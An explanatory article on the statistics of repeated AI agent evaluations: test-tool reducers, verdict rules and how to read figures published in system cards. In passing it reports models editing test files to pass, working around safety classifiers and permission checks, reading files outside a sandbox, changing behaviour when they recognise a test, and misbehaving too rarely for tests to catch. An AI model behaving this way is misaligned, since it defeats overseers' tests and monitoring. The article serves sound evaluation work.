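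An agent can cause a crash without being reckless. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models began by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Anthropic found that this worked under generous memory limits, but under tight ones the run ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution. If customers get the same tight limit, the run should count as a failure. If the test limit is tighter than the product's, the harness is at fault, and the team should raise the limit and repeat every run of that case, including those that passed.

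The team still has to decide how to count crashes when testing whether the agent edits test files. As with a timeout, an unchanged file isn't a proper pass, because the agent might have edited it later in the run. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* includes an option to grade whatever state a crashed run had reached, but this would record a pass. It is safer to count these runs separately, along with crashes that nobody can explain. If 100 runs contain eight edits, 85 clean runs and seven of these crashes, the share of runs with an edit could have been anywhere from 8% to 15%. If the limit is 10%, the verdict is inconclusive even before allowing for chance. In a test case about reckless commands, any of the seven crashes that the agent caused with such a command would count as a failure.

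## How today's tools and published evaluations turn repeated runs into a verdict

Most teams let a testing tool count the clean runs, edits and crashes. Some tools show every run, while others reduce the runs of a test case to one number, using a rule that may be a default nobody on the team chose. Readers of published evaluations face the same problem, because a reported failure rate of 3% can mean very different things depending on how many times the developer ran each scenario and how it combined the results.

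### Tools without a verdict rule

In 2025, Dobslaw and colleagues examined three popular open-source tools for testing applications built on language models: Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard. All three offered many ways to grade an output, but they treated each run as a separate result and couldn't combine several runs of the same input. Giskard calculated pass rates over a whole dataset, such as 70% for politeness, but these rates don't measure how consistent a model is on any one input.

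General-purpose tools have the same gap. According to Huo and colleagues, PyTest and Unittest have no built-in support for checking outputs that vary, and teams choose acceptable failure thresholds for each project. Huo and colleagues want test frameworks to offer checks on the distribution of results over repeated runs, roughly as ProbTest and AgentAssay do.

### Seven out of ten instead of a tick

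pytest-probability, a plug-in for PyTest, runs every test case a chosen number of times and prints the fraction that passed, followed by a label.

| Results of the runs | Label |
|---|---|
| All passed | pass |
| Some passed, some failed | flaky |
| Some passed, some stopped with an error | errored |
| None passed, at least one failed | fail |
| All stopped with an error | error |

The plug-in reports a case that passes seven of ten runs as "7/10 FLAKY". With a single run, the developer would have seen a pass 70% of the time and missed the failures. The plug-in also counts errors in the total, so seven passes and three crashes appear as 7/10, not 7/7.

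Ten runs are too few to justify these labels. The documentation calls a case that always passed "trustworthy", but ten passes can't rule out that the agent edits the test in one run in ten. It describes a case that never passed as broken, "at least deterministically so", although 0/10 is compatible with a pass rate as high as 28%. For 7/10, the Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%.

According to the documentation, the harness is also at fault when every run ends in an error. The plug-in records a failure only when an assertion fails, and it records any other exception as an error. If the model returns badly formed data that crashes the program reading it, the plug-in will therefore record an error, even though the model caused the crash. Developers can avoid this by catching the exception and turning it into a failed assertion.

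PyTest's option to rerun only the tests that failed last time can also mislead developers. The plug-in treats each run as a separate test, so after a 7/10 result the option repeats only the three failed runs, when all ten need repeating. If the pass rate is still 0.7, all three will pass 34% of the time, and the developer may think the problem has gone away.

### How Inspect combines runs

Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI develops with Meridian Labs, includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*. In Inspect, a sample is a test case and an epoch is one repetition of it. A function called a reducer combines each sample's epochs into one score, and a metric such as accuracy then combines the scores across samples. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the reducers, and the table applies some of them to a case in which the coding agent left the test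 alone in seven of ten runs.

| Reducer | What it calculates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| mean (the default) | Average grade | 0.7 |
| mode | Most common grade | 1 |
| max | Best grade | 1 |
| pass_at_3 | Chance that at least one of three runs passes | 0.992 |
| pass_k_3 | Chance that all three runs pass | 0.292 |
| at_least_10 | 1 if at least ten runs pass, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Inspect's default reducer suits behavioural tests because it preserves the pass rate. Inspect also normally calculates the standard error from one combined score per sample, so 20 prompts with ten runs each are not treated as 200 independent results. If a team switches the reducers off, they are, because the usual metrics then receive every run as a separate score.

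The majority reducer gives a case the grade that more than half of its runs received, and leaves the case unscored if no grade has a majority. If an agent edits the test in exactly five of ten runs, that case has no score, and the team may overlook one of its worst results. An odd number of runs avoids ties between pass and fail.

Changing the number of runs can also change how strict a rule is. Suppose an evaluation specifies five epochs and the reducer at_least_5, so that all five runs must pass. If a user asks for 20 epochs, Inspect keeps the reducer, so only five of the 20 runs have to pass. An agent that edits the test half the time has a 3% chance of passing under the original rule and a 99.4% chance under the new one.

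Inspect can also lose a behavioural result added to a capability test. Suppose the main score records whether the agent repaired the code, and the score's metadata records whether it edited the test. Inspect averages the main score over the epochs but keeps only the first epoch's metadata. If the agent edits the test with probability p = 0.1 in each of ten epochs, there is a 65% chance that at least one epoch contains an edit but only a 10% chance that the combined record shows one. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns about this and tells developers to put anything that needs combining into the score itself.

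Inspect offers Wilson intervals and recommends them for pass/fail scores. UK AISI suggests using confidence intervals to check whether two models' results overlap, but overlap is a poor test of whether the models differ. If one version passes 180 of 200 runs and the next passes 164, the Wilson intervals overlap, at 85.1% to 93.4% and 76.1% to 86.7%. Yet two equally good versions would differ by at least that much only about 2% of the time. A team looking for a regression should calculate an interval for the difference instead.

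Evaluation authors can choose which number Inspect shows first, and the log records that choice and the reducer used to compute the number. A safety evaluation that puts pass_at_5 first will show a flattering number, but anyone with the log can see how it was produced.

### What a published percentage is a share of

Readers of a published evaluation rarely have the log. They often have only a percentage, and developers and evaluators calculate percentages from different units.

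| Result | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, hacking tasks, 2025: 55% | Tasks | At least one success in ten attempts |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, getting around safeguards: under 0.01% | Monitored completions | Monitoring caught the behaviour |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, evaluation awareness: 43% | Transcripts | A score of 6 or more out of 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, reaching outside its sandbox: 3.1% | Scenarios | Use of outside credentials or files |

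The first figure comes from *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, in which UK AISI gave models private hacking exercises. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. Counting a task as solved after one success suits a capability test, but the resulting figure is not the chance of success on a single attempt. A task that a model solves in only 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of counting as solved. UK AISI tells readers that the measure is pass@k and that pass rates are its main statistics.

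The second figure, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers the model's use inside the company. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. Monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with permission checks disabled. A completion is one output of the model, and an agent may produce hundreds per task. If a task takes 200 completions and each incident happens in a different task, a rate of 0.01% per completion is 2% per task. The true rate is higher if the monitoring misses cases.

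Monitoring has a big advantage over testing, though, because it covers far more runs. An agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs will pass a 300-run test 97% of the time, whereas a million monitored runs would contain about 100 incidents. The same system card has a section on "intentionally taking actions very rarely", which Anthropic lists among the capabilities that could help a model evade safeguards. A model that did this reliably could misbehave too rarely for any test of practical size to detect.

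The third figure is how often Mythos 5.2 noticed that it was being tested and let that affect what it did. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

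This rule gives a clear verdict for a single run, and its cut-off has a meaning. But cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common evaluation awareness was, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour. This matters for every other rate in the system card, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will fail more often in use than in the test, and repeating the test won't reveal the difference.

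### The 3.1% sandbox figure

For the fourth figure, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and checked whether they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

The improvement over Mythos 5 is beyond reasonable doubt unless the test was tiny. About 20 independent runs of each model are enough to detect a difference between 39% and 3.1%, according to the sample-size formula for regressions. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, is therefore well supported for the comparison with Mythos 5.

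In the comparison with Opus 5.5, however, detecting a difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would take about 130,000 independent runs of each model, or somewhat fewer if both faced the same scenarios. If both models had the same number of graded results, there must have been at least 359 for each, because no smaller number can produce both percentages after rounding. With 360 results each, the counts would be 11 and 12, a difference of one case. The Wilson interval for 11 out of 360 is 1.7% to 5.4%.

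A "share of scenarios" also depends on the verdict rule if each scenario is run several times, because the developer has to decide when a scenario counts as a failure. With one run per scenario, the share is the average failure rate. The table shows the failure rate per run that would produce 3.1% under each of four possible rules, assuming every scenario had the same rate.

| A scenario counts as a failure if | Failure rate per run |
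|---|---|
| Its only run fails | 3.1% |
| Any of ten runs fails | 0.3% |
| Most of three runs fail | 10.5% |
| All three runs fail | 31% |

The highest of these rates is about 100 times the lowest. Readers need to know the number of runs and the rule for turning them into a verdict before they can compare the 3.1% with another company's figure or use it to estimate how often an agent will reach outside its sandbox over a year.

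Even then, an average can't show whether the failures are spread over all scenarios or concentrated in a few, but a list of failures by scenario would. If the failures are concentrated, Anthropic could look for what those scenarios have in common and perhaps fix it.

As with any provocative test case, the rate in the weakened sandbox doesn't apply to ordinary use. Rates may also differ between products. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stricter safeguards. Pogorelec reports that when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, the customer gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8. A failure rate measured on Mythos may therefore be wrong for Fable's customers. In the system card for the previous versions, Anthropic handles this well by specifying in each section which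 of the two it tested.

### Evaluations that do give the number of runs

Summaries of two earlier Anthropic system cards include run counts. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the April 2026 card, describes an automated audit of 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, or two sessions per scenario. This design is close to the best for estimating an average rate across scenarios. If a behaviour never appeared, its average rate would probably be below 0.13%, or below 0.26% in the worst case, where both sessions of a scenario always gave the same result. But two sessions are too few to rule out the behaviour in any individual scenario.

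The June 2026 card took the opposite approach for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts per scenario, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). A large number makes sense here because real attackers can keep trying. But if an agent resists 99% of single attacks, 87% of attackers who make 200 independent attempts will still succeed at least once, so a good report gives the success rates for both a single attempt and all 200.

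Digital Applied reports that Anthropic averaged five trials for coding benchmarks at the default sampling settings, which most customers will also use. This is reasonable for an average over hundreds of tasks, but not for a verdict on a single task.

### "Within the margin of error"

Anthropic's system cards sometimes describe a small decline as statistical noise. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1's net accuracy was slightly below Mythos 5's but "within error bars". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports election-integrity results slightly lower than Opus 5's but "within the margin of error".

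These remarks keep readers from treating every small difference as real, but they don't show that the new model is as good as the old one. With 50 runs of each version, a real drop in the pass rate from 0.9 to 0.8 will fall within the usual 95% margin about 70% of the time. Smaller tests have wider margins, which make regressions easier to miss. For a regression test, "within the margin of error" should normally mean inconclusive, and the developer can make that result more informative by reporting the largest decline consistent with the data.

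Anthropic does call one result "inconclusive", but for a different reason. It tested how well a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a covert influence campaign. The variant scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning so easy that it can't separate strong models, and because the targets were simulated people.

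Those doubts are sensible, and more runs wouldn't settle them. But the second doubt applies equally to a low score. If a company won't count a worrying result because the targets were simulated, it shouldn't treat a good result on the same test as reassuring.

The same card handles a single serious failure well by reporting it separately, since an average over thousands of runs would have hidden it. An external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic reported the incident even though it rated the severity as low.

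### Verdicts that rest on judgement

Some published verdicts don't follow from any rule about runs. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR couldn't use these tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. Repeating the same tasks would have made the pass rates more precise but wouldn't have set that limit.

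In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. This is a reasonable way to report a judgement about capability, since readers can see the basis for it. The same kind of evidence would be poor support for a claim that a model rarely misbehaves, because that claim is about a rate.

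Anthropic similarly combines many kinds of evidence when it decides whether a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the company's decision on biological weapons but complains that nobody outside knows what score would have led to the opposite decision. He writes that the number is going up but is "not yet high enough". Expert judgement may be unavoidable for such complex risks. For events that are easy to count, such as edited tests or sandbox escapes, a developer could publish the limit and the planned number of runs before testing, so that readers could check the verdict.
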